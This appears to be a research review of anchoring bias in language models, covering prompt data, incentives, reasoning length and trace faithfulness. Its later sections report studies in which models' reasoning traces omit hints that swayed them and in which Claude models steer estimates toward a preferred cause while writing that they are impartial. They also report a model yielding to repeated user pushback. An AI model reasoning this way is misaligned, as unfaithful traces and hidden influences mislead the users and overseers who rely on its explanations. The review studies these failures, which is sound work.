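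In other runs, a sentence after the brief attributed a price to an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an earlier analysis or another language model. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the test with two weaker briefs. One replaced exact figures with ranges, so that the unit cost became $9 to $15. The other left out the target margin and the cost of attracting a customer. Their average shifts give these anchoring indices for suggestions about 20 per cent above and below each model's usual price:

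| Model | Full brief | Ranges instead of figures | Two items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The full brief lowered the index by only about a tenth compared with the brief that left out two items. We would expect a much larger drop if models followed a suggestion only because they lacked information.

This is weaker evidence for a persistent bias than it may seem. Every condition had useful data, since even the shortest brief included the unit cost and competitors' prices, and the full brief still left a wide range of sensible prices. The suggestions were also informative anchors, because a consulting firm's price may reflect knowledge that isn't in the brief. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have allowed for this to some extent, as its index was 0.63 for McKinsey's suggestions and 0.30 for the intern's.

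Both models also gave less weight to absurd prices. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average by only about 50 cents and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.55. The brief may have helped them reject such a price, but general knowledge of what T-shirts cost may have too. Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test extreme prices with the weaker briefs, a comparison that could have separated these two explanations.

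Some of this resistance disappeared when the suggestion came later. Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended exactly $160 when that price was in the original prompt. In another version, the model first gave its own price, and the user then asked "Are you sure" and cited the $160 suggestion. After one such challenge, 12.6 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed to $160, and after up to five, 83.4 per cent had. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted it. Repeated challenges also put social pressure on a model, so this isn't purely anchoring, but it shows that a single-prompt test can miss a good deal of susceptibility.

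Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a suggested price of $10 much less often, in only 13 per cent of cases after the same series of challenges. A price of $10 is below the cost of making the shirt, whereas $160 would be very profitable if anyone paid it. Correct data may protect a model best when they give it a definite reason to reject the anchor.

### Evidence supplied and evidence to be found

Correct data may also be available to a model without being in the prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied ten models that could search a small collection of documents. Xiao and Yu made up the names and facts, so the models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the right and wrong documents changed. The model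 could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document.

This experiment tested the effect of document order rather than of numbers. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of answers that adopted its claim by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Fable 5, had too many missing responses to be sure even of the direction of the effect. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence in the prompt in full, they detected an effect of order in only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 percentage points.

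Complete evidence seems to protect a model from a misleading first impression, but the version that supplied all the evidence may simply have been an easier task. Models that had to search for evidence saw only short previews until they used a call to open a document, and the version with all the evidence also shuffled the remaining documents.

Which documents the models opened explains part of the difference. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one. It adopted the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the other 142 trials, in which it hadn't read that document in full. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document supporting the right answer in 193 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them.

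### A four-condition experiment

A cleaner test would independently vary whether the prompt includes the answer and whether it includes an irrelevant number. The question should be about an invented quantity, such as the yearly output of a fictional mine, so that the answer can't be in the model's training data.

| | No number from the generator | Number from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Output not stated** | How the model guesses when it has no information | Whether the number moves a guess |
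| **Output stated as 340 tonnes** | Whether the model reads the answer correctly | Whether the number moves a known answer |

In the right-hand column, the prompt would include a number attributed to a random-number generator, 510 in half the runs and 227 in the other half, so that an anchoring index could be calculated for each row. In the left-hand column, the prompt would mention the generator without giving a number, so that a difference between the columns could not be due to an odd extra sentence.

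The top row is necessary because some models may ignore the number even when they know nothing about the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, showed no clear movement towards random numbers in Jhang's experiment. If such a model also ignored the number when the prompt stated the output, we couldn't tell whether the correct data had prevented anchoring. But if a model's index fell from 0.6 in the top row to zero in the bottom row, the data would have removed the effect from its answers. A fall to only 0.5 would support the view that the bias persists. The model's output probabilities in the same runs would show whether the number still had a smaller effect when the index calculated from the answers was zero.

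Copying a stated figure is so easy that many models might pass, so the experiment should also include harder versions. The prompt could describe 17 shafts that each produce 20 tonnes, then add further steps. It could also surround the question with other material. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable method: it surrounds a target problem with up to 49 others, keeping the earlier ones each time it adds more. If anchoring returned as the task became harder, that would mean stating the answer had hidden the anchoring without removing it.

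The experiment would need many questions as well as repeated runs. If a model never followed the number in 300 independent trials, we could be about 95 per cent confident that it follows it less than 1 per cent of the time. If all 300 trials used the same question, that conclusion would not extend to other questions.

For people, the nearest equivalent is the forecasting experiment by Meub and colleagues. Participants could have calculated the answer, but an anchor still cut the share of correct unpaid forecasts by nearly two-thirds. The closest figure for a language model comes from the business messages, where GPT-4.1 lost about a tenth of its correct answers. But those anchors were labels, and GPT-4.1 had to apply a policy rather than calculate a number. A fair comparison would involve testing people and models on the same fictional mine, with the same figures and random numbers.

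## What could count as an incentive for a model

People who are offered money for a good answer read the offer, want the money and spend more time or attention on the question, which sometimes improves their answer. In Nairobi, students with a month's income at stake took longer over the anchoring questions, but the extra time did not weaken the anchor's effect. A language model might not make the extra effort at all, because it has no use for money, nobody actually pays it, and it may not be able to try harder.

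### Three candidates

Three things might affect a model the way payment affects people: a reward or threat stated in the prompt, a larger allowance for reasoning, and reward during training.

Promising money in the prompt is the incentive closest to the one in the human experiment. In both cases, the experimenter adds a sentence, leaves the question and the participant's abilities unchanged, and lets the participant decide how much work to do. But the resemblance may be superficial, because any change to a model's context can change its answer. Models learn from human writing, in which people often offer good money for important work, so a careful answer may be a likely continuation of a prompt that offers money. If that is why a promise of $100 improves an estimate, a promise of $1 or the words "this is important" might work just as well.

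Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning is like giving students more time without a reason to use it, and models do not always use it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort settings. The reasoning traces were about equally long at every setting on arithmetic, and the differences were modest on harder tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that models learn during training how much reasoning to use on each kind of problem. Longer reasoning may not help with anchoring either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, raising the limit from 0 to 8,192 tokens made the models reason more but did not reliably reduce their bias.

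Reinforcement learning uses reward to change the model itself during training. The model doesn't have to read about the reward or expect it, so the closest human parallel is practice with feedback. If Hu and Wang are right, though, training also determines how hard a model works, so promising a reward in the prompt may have little further effect.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

In 2023, some users of ChatGPT began promising it tips for good answers, and others threatened it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites early research on similar prompts by Li and colleagues, who reported that emotional appeals could improve performance, and by Bsharat and colleagues, who studied prompts that promised a tip.

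Later tests found much smaller effects. In one of their Prompting Science reports, Meincke, Mollick, Mollick and Shapiro (2025) tried offering models tips and threatening them on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall scores. Changing the prompt could raise or lower accuracy considerably on individual questions, but it was hard to predict which.

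Tests of emotional appeals had similar results. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the change depended on the task, the model and the emotion. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), human-written encouragement changed accuracy the most, by 2.2 per cent, while human-written angry additions changed it by 0.1 per cent.

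Chance can easily produce a large change on a single question. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, and an experimenter asks it 20 times with a promised tip and 20 times without. Even if the tip has no effect, the two counts of correct answers will differ by two or three on average, or more than 10 percentage points. Among hundreds of such questions, about one in twelve will show a difference of 30 points or more.

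Some of the variation seems real. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* also describes a system that learns to choose an emotional opening for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using no emotion or averaging over the fixed openings. This suggests an effect of wording rather than of an incentive, because we would expect an incentive to push accuracy in the same direction on most questions.

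### Fifty cents for a correct answer

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of promised pay on recent models. The test covered 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. One prompt stated that the model would receive no payment, and another promised $0.50 per correct answer. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each prompt.

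The models answered correctly 68.1 per cent of the time without the promise of pay and 68.6 per cent with it. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with or without the promise. Each average is based on 3,680 answers, so the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points, and the experiment rules out an average gain of more than about three. Some of the published p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the conclusion does not depend on them because every estimated effect is smaller than its standard error.

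Four of the tasks left little room for a gain, because the models already scored between 90 and 100 per cent on them. The others left plenty, especially sudoku at 25 per cent and counting zeros at 27 per cent. A more serious problem is that Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer ones as wrong. A model that responded to the promise by reasoning for longer could have lost marks for it. Every prompt, with or without the promise of payment, also told the model to be as accurate as possible, so the promise was added to an existing request for accuracy.

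Belotti and colleagues argue that a model cannot vary its effort, because each prompt sets off a fixed computation. This is roughly true of a single token, which takes a similar amount of computation whatever the prompt contains, but the wording of a prompt can change how many tokens the model generates. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a test in which gpt-oss-20b solved the same math problems under prompts that praised either caution or confidence. Praise for caution made the hidden reasoning about 550 characters longer and made the model hedge more often. The incentive's effect on accuracy was less clear. At the high reasoning setting, the model was right in 19 of 24 runs with praise for caution and 16 of 24 with praise for confidence, a difference too small to rely on. At the medium setting, there was no difference.

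### Larger promises and exam points

Bonuses larger than $0.50 have not had a consistent effect either. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, promised $1,000 to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models rated their own motivation higher and chose a task more often when it came with the reward, but their performance improved only in some cases. Presenting the money as something to lose worked better than as something to gain in every model except Llama 3.1. A model's report that it is motivated is therefore weak evidence that it will do better work.

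Discouragement had a more consistent effect. Models told in one prompt that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard" gave shorter and worse answers. This may not involve motivation, since the sentence is close to an instruction to do less.

Promises of money to a model are empty, so a fairer test might use a reward that counts within the task. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems. The problems in each exam shared a token budget, and the prompt asked the model to maximise its total score. In one version, each problem was shown with a randomly assigned value between 1 and 15 points, so it would be sensible to spend few tokens on a hard problem worth one point.

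The models barely took the values into account. The correlation between a problem's value and the tokens used on it was 0.00 in the short exams, 0.04 in the medium ones and 0.11 in the long ones. A problem's position mattered much more, with correlations of −0.17, −0.38 and −0.48, because the models worked mostly in exam order and ran short of tokens later. When told to plan, most spread their work more evenly but still did not favour the valuable problems.

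So an incentive can fail even when it is part of the task's own scoring. But Fan and colleagues tested how models divide effort between problems, which also requires estimating how long each will take. A model that divides its effort badly might still work harder on a single question if the prompt made that question more valuable.

### Already doing its best, or unmoved by the promise

A promise of a reward may have no effect because the model is already performing as well as it can, or because the model could do better but the promise doesn't lead it to. We can tell these apart by testing whether something else improves the same model's work on the same task. For example, if a direct request for more effort improves the work when the promise doesn't, the model was not at its limit.

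Zhou and Ackerman made this comparison for writing. Their seven models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and worked out its order of preference, which predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese, as if for a competition. For each task, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without being shown the promised outcomes.

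Entries written for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons with entries written for one it ranked low (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. Preferred outcomes also brought no improvement over a standard competition prompt. The models could evidently do better, because when an appeal for good work was added to that prompt, their entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with those written without it.

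The appeal asked for effort but also stressed how important the competition was. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. But it also improved other qualities, such as the depth of argument in essays. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2 per cent, though the model had nothing more to gain. This fits the idea that such sentences work by describing the kind of answer that should follow.

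However, the models did respond to consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for which the prompt specified no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that post-training probably discourages models from supporting, so the low win rate may reflect a learned reluctance to help those causes.

Estimates may work differently from essays. Almost any model can add detail to an essay when asked, but it can't recall a figure it never learned. The explanation that a model is already doing its best is therefore more plausible for factual questions than for essays, and needs to be tested separately on factual questions.

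### An experiment with stakes and anchors

No published experiment seems to vary both the stated stakes and an anchor for a language model, so the human result has no direct counterpart. Such an experiment could use the two Nairobi bonuses. Each prompt would either state that accuracy earns nothing or promise $1.30 or $130 for an estimate close to the true value. It would also give a high or low number from a random-number generator, or mention the generator without giving a number, for a total of nine prompts per question.

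The experimenter would grade the questions by difficulty for each model, using runs without an anchor or a promise. The grades would separate questions the model nearly always gets right, questions it gets roughly right, and questions on which its answers vary widely. Another group of questions would include the data needed to calculate the answer. The main experiment would need fresh runs, because lucky answers during grading would make some questions look easier for the model than they are.

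Promising a model a reward can't reduce anchoring on questions where the model doesn't anchor, which may include most of those it knows well. On unfamiliar questions, more thought can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, though it might lead the model to disregard a random number. The best questions for testing an incentive are those whose answers the model knows roughly or can calculate, because more work could plausibly improve its answers.

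Three further prompts would help explain the result. One would ask for more effort without offering anything. Another would tell the model to make its own estimate before considering any number it was given. The last would mention $130 without linking it to accuracy, for example as the price of an unrelated purchase.

| Result on questions where the model anchors | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
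| The promise has no effect, but the request for effort lowers the index | The model could do better, and the promise does not lead it to |
| Only the instruction to estimate first lowers the index | The model lacks a good method, not effort |
| None of the prompts lowers the index | The model may already be doing its best |
| The promise lengthens the reasoning but leaves the index unchanged | Extra work does not help, as in Nairobi |
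| The promise and the unrelated $130 lower the index equally | The promise acts as wording |
| Only the promise lowers the index, and $130 lowers it more than $1.30 | The promise acts like an incentive |

The number of questions would matter more than the number of runs per question. If the effect of the promise on the index had a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, 100 questions would give the average effect to within about 0.1, and 400 to within about 0.05. The margin in Nairobi was about 0.14. Where possible, the experimenter should also read the model's output probabilities. A promise might lower the index only by raising the model's confidence, in which case the anchoring could return on harder questions.

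## Whether reasoning reduces anchoring or only explains the answer

A longer reasoning trace makes a model do more work on a question, which a promise of money may not. Developers train models to reason at length because it improves their results in mathematics and programming, but the benefit for anchoring is less obvious. When more was at stake, the students in Nairobi also spent longer on their answers, but they followed the anchor just as closely. A trace might help a model more than extra time helped the students, because the model can write down its own estimate and compare the anchor with it. But the anchor might also influence the trace, so that the model writes a plausible argument for a biased number.

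### The case that reasoning helps

The two reasoning models in SynAnchors, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the smallest shares of anchored questions. But on the 60 two-step questions, where the evidence of anchoring is stronger, they followed the anchor on only two or three fewer questions than GPT-4o. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could explain such a small gap. Qwen3-235B may also appear less anchored than it is. To save money, Huang and colleagues collected only 30 answers per question from it instead of 100, which makes a real effect less likely to reach statistical significance.

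The test of their standard-setting prompt avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. The prompt had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B work out their own criteria in up to 128 tokens before answering again. The average two-step index fell from 0.394 to 0.305 in Llama and from 0.463 to 0.344 in Qwen. Five of the eight measures across the two models improved, but the share of priming questions that counted as anchored rose in both models, from 29 to 33.3 per cent in Llama and from 35 to 50 per cent in Qwen.

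A second attempt alone does not explain the improvement on two-step questions. When Huang and colleagues simply asked the models to rethink their answers, the index fell only to 0.368 in Llama and rose to 0.557 in Qwen. But the standard-setting prompt also warned the models about accepting a reference value, and that warning alone might have produced the improvement. The experiment did not test the warning without room to reason.

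Takenami and colleagues tested reasoning in simulated negotiations over 161 products. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with its own target price. In some negotiations, they prompted the seller to open with an offer above its target. In others, they also told the buyer that the seller was using this tactic. A buyer scored 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price it should accept, which they set at 70 per cent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. They measured susceptibility as the drop in the buyer's score when the seller used the tactic.

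| Buyer | Drop when not told of the tactic | Drop when told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment with target prices of $1,530 and $2,550, a drop of 0.40 means paying about $286 more.

QwQ is based on Qwen2.5, so these two models make a closer comparison than o1 and GPT-4o, but the extra training may have changed more than the length of QwQ's reasoning. Both reasoning models also got better prices when the seller used no tactic, so they may be better at bargaining in general. The drop in score is not a pure measure of anchoring either, because the opening price is an informative anchor and a seller told to open high may also concede less later.

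The result for o1 fits the finding by Simmons and colleagues that effort helps people who know which way to adjust. Without a warning, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt that the opening price was inflated, it was clear that the right price was lower, and o1's extra reasoning may then have helped.

Running one model at two reasoning settings gives a cleaner comparison. In Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the "reliable" source less at its high setting than at its low one, although the intervals overlap slightly and the anchor was informative. With random numbers, there was almost no anchoring for reasoning to reduce at either setting.

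### Counting the reasoning tokens

In October 2026, Obada Kraishan published a more systematic test in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. If reasoning corrects bias, a model's bias should shrink as it reasons more. Kraishan gave seven models 30 scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 calls. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing element, such as an anchor. The models chose one of 7 or 11 numbered options, and Kraishan collected ten answers for each combination of model, reasoning limit, scenario and version.

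The bias score was

score = direction × (average option with the biasing element − average option in the control) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where the direction is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. The score runs from −1 to 1. If an anchor moves the average choice from option 4.0 to option 5.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.16. This is not an anchoring index, because it divides the shift by the length of the answer scale and not by the gap between two anchors.

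All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.163 (95 per cent interval 0.111 to 0.215). The reasoning version of Qwen3 had the lowest score, 0.11, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the highest, 0.20. This is slight evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring, but it comes from only five scenarios.

Kraishan asked for reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens each call actually used. The averages were very different from the limits:

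| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

All calls went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different providers, and the providers handled the reasoning limit differently. Anthropic enforced it, but Claude never came close to the larger limits. OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converted the number into one, and GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length at all three positive limits. Nothing enforced the limit for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52 per cent of Qwen3's exceeded it. Neither model could run with reasoning switched off, so Kraishan discarded their results at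 a limit of 0 and used related models without reasoning for comparison.

GPT-5.1's token limit rose eightfold between the second column and the last, but its reasoning did not. Kraishan therefore compared bias, measured as the average size of the shift in either direction across all six biases, with the tokens actually used. Bias did not fall reliably with longer reasoning in any model. For Claude, whose reasoning varied most clearly with the limit, bias changed by +0.003 per doubling of tokens (p = .259). GPT-5.1's bias rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but this is effectively a comparison between no reasoning and about 120 tokens of it.

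The evidence against a benefit is weaker for Qwen3. Its bias changed by an estimated −0.066 per doubling (p = .213), and its average bias was about 0.30. A true reduction of that size would matter a good deal, but the test was too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out.

Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version or a related non-reasoning model. The reasoning models' bias was 0.031 higher on average, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This average also covers all six biases, four of which went in the opposite direction from people's in every model, so it provides little evidence about anchoring. A separate test of anchoring found no reliable change with longer reasoning, but it used only five scenarios, so it could have detected only a large change.

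The amount of reasoning was also modest. GPT-5.1's 120 tokens amount to a short paragraph, and the longest average for any scenario was about 3,400 tokens. The scenarios asked for judgments with no known right answer, so reasoning could not produce a correct figure to replace the anchor. Payment likewise had the least effect on people when they had no way to work out the answer. Kraishan's results are therefore good evidence that a little more reasoning doesn't remove anchoring from judgment calls, but they don't cover questions that a model can solve by calculation.

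### Restating the numbers

For the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan also added an instruction telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by 0.004 to 0.036. The average fall was 0.015, which is roughly a tenth of the effect, or 0.15 of an option on an 11-option scale. Five of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse.

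The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). With only five scenarios, simply counting how many moved in each direction cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even if the instruction had no effect, all five would move the same way 6.25 per cent of the time.

It is unclear why restating a number should reduce its influence. The instruction may make the model treat the anchor as one figure among several, or any small task before the answer might have the same effect. Kraishan could have tested this by asking the models to restate something else, such as the names in the scenario. The control version also lacked the instruction, so the fall in the anchor's measured influence could partly reflect a general effect of the instruction on the models' choices.

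Kraishan notes that this one line lowered anchoring in every scenario, while longer reasoning did not. But the analysis of reasoning length could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.015, so we can't conclude that restating works better. The standard-setting prompt lowered the two-step index by about a quarter, though in much smaller models and on different questions. An instruction that leads a model to its own estimate may reduce anchoring more than one that only repeats the figures.

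### What traces disclose

Reasoning might reveal an anchor's influence even if it doesn't reliably remove it. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check whether DeepSeek-R1's traces explicitly mentioned the anchor in SynAnchors questions. They found that the traces mentioned it less often on questions with weak anchoring, and suggest that other information had diluted the anchor's influence. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if some questions gave the model more to think about. A mention is also ambiguous, because a model may bring up a number to reject it.

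Tests with hints measure more directly what traces leave out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that switched to the suggested answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a larger test of the same kind.

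Young gave 498 questions to 12 open models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

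These rates depend heavily on the method. Young reported 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or because the provider had updated the model. The rates also vary with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 68.3 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's traces, while a combination of keyword searches and other models found one in 98.9 per cent.

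The hint about an earlier conversation had the lowest rate, 35.5 per cent. Of the six hints, it is the closest to a two-step anchoring question, in which the model has already given one answer about the anchor. But some of the switches may have happened by chance, because Young ran each question once per condition and even an irrelevant extra sentence can change a model's answer. Models switched in only about 11 per cent of runs with this hint, so chance could account for a substantial part of those switches. We would not expect a trace to mention the hint if it made no difference to the answer.

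Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models questions without a settled answer, along with material that revealed the user's leanings, and checked whether the reasoning traces stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user. This test is stricter than checking whether the traces mention the user's leanings, because a trace can mention them without stating a decision to act on them. Likewise, a trace can mention an anchor of 2,500 without giving it as a reason for the estimate.

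In every model, traces recorded this decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the material came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. In practice, anchors often arrive this way, for instance as an old figure in a document the model has retrieved.

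However, some of the omissions may have occurred because there was no influence to report. Each question had two sides, and the answers took the user's side only 43 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, so some answers could have matched the user's preference by coincidence.

### Estimates that drift towards a threshold

Many recent models ignore hints, so tests that use hints are less useful for them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found an influence that still works on these models. They asked models for estimates such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user told the model that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second prompt swapped the causes but was otherwise identical.

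The threshold was the model's own median answer without the note about the donation, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. Betley and colleagues calculated

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

and found values of about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This means that about 90 per cent of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, or 58 per cent.

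Claude often wrote in its traces that the donation had no influence. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions to get 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, it called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed. The developer provides only summaries of these traces, but Betley and colleagues also examined full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model almost never acknowledged the influence. Qwen3.6, by contrast, often wrote that it should aim for the good cause.

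Both prompts contained the same threshold, so any pull towards the number itself cancels out, and this bias was not anchoring. But the experiment shows that a current model can write out a detailed calculation, state that it is impartial and still reach a biased estimate. An anchor could work in a similar way, by influencing which assumptions a model uses. Each step would look reasonable, but the trace would not explain why the model stopped at that number.

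The experiment also shows why comparing long reasoning traces with short ones can mislead. In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. But models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold than when it fell on the good side, so the length of a trace was partly a result of the estimate. The same problem could affect Kraishan's results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, because those models largely determined how long they reasoned.

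### A trace that never mentions the anchor

Suppose a model estimates the number of fjords in Norway after seeing an anchor of 2,500, and its trace includes only the length of the coast and the typical distance between fjords. The anchor may have had no effect, or it may have led the model to assume a shorter distance between fjords, which gives a higher total. The trace could be the same in both cases, so we could not tell from reading it which explanation is right.

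An experimenter can test whether an anchor influences a model's answers by running a prompt many times with a high anchor and many times with a low one, keeping every other word the same. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the anchor influenced them, whether or not the reasoning traces mention it. If they don't, the anchor may still have a small influence that the experiment didn't detect.

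Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this principle to build an automated search for hidden influences. They changed one detail in a job, loan or university application and counted the decisions that flipped in each direction. If significantly more flipped one way than the other, and the traces mentioned the detail in at most 30 per cent of the flipped cases, they classed it as an unreported bias. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

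Applied to anchoring, the combination of answers and traces would have four possible outcomes:

| | Traces rarely mention the anchor | Traces often mention the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers stay the same** | No sign of influence | The model considers the anchor and sets it aside |
| **Answers move towards the anchor** | Unreported influence | Influence that the traces may or may not acknowledge |

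The experiment can also show how much influence goes unreported. Suppose a model's estimates average 100 without an anchor, 80 after an anchor of 50 and 120 after an anchor of 150. If no estimate goes beyond the anchor, each one can move by at most 50. An average movement of 20 then requires the anchor to have affected at least 40 per cent of the runs. If only 10 per cent of the traces acknowledge using the anchor, it must have affected at least another 30 per cent without acknowledgment. Betley and colleagues use similar reasoning to set a lower limit on unreported bias. This method can't identify which runs the anchor affected, because a model's answers also vary at random.

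An anchor that the model doesn't report may change the reasoning trace, which then changes the answer, or it may affect the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the direct effect, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives evidence that traces also affect answers. Three models included certain expected items in over 99 per cent of their normal answers, and inserting a hint into the trace cut this to below 15 per cent in the Qwen models.

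A hint may also reduce how much the reasoning trace affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes 100 examples in which a hint in the prompt suggested an answer. The model switched to that answer in 58 of them and had already agreed with it in 37. Adding the hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer. That number hardly changed in the five examples where the model resisted the hint, but five are too few to generalize from.

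To test whether an anchor affects the answer through the reasoning trace or separately from it, an experimenter could pair a trace written after a low anchor with a prompt containing a high one, then let the model complete the answer. If the answer stayed low, the anchor would be working mainly through the trace, and a careful reader might find its influence in the trace's assumptions. If the answer rose, at least part of the influence would be bypassing the trace, and reading the trace would not reveal that part.

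## What an anchor changes inside a model

An anchor can influence a model without changing its answer or appearing in its reasoning trace. Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and an anchor of 60 raises the probability of 60 from 5 to 25 per cent:

| Answer | Probability without an anchor | Probability after an anchor of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 70% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
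| 60 | 5% | 25% |

The anchor raises the probability-weighted average from 40.5 to 44.5, and a model that draws its answers at random, according to their probabilities, answers 60 five times as often. The most likely answer and the median are both 40 with or without the anchor. Someone who tested a model set to always give its most likely answer would therefore see 40 in every run and conclude that the anchor had no effect.

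The same influence could change the answer to a harder question. Here, the anchor multiplied the probability of 60 relative to that of 40 by seven. Suppose that on the harder question, without the anchor, the model assigns 40 per cent to the answer 40 and 10 per cent to 60. If the anchor also multiplies that ratio by seven, 60 becomes more probable than 40.

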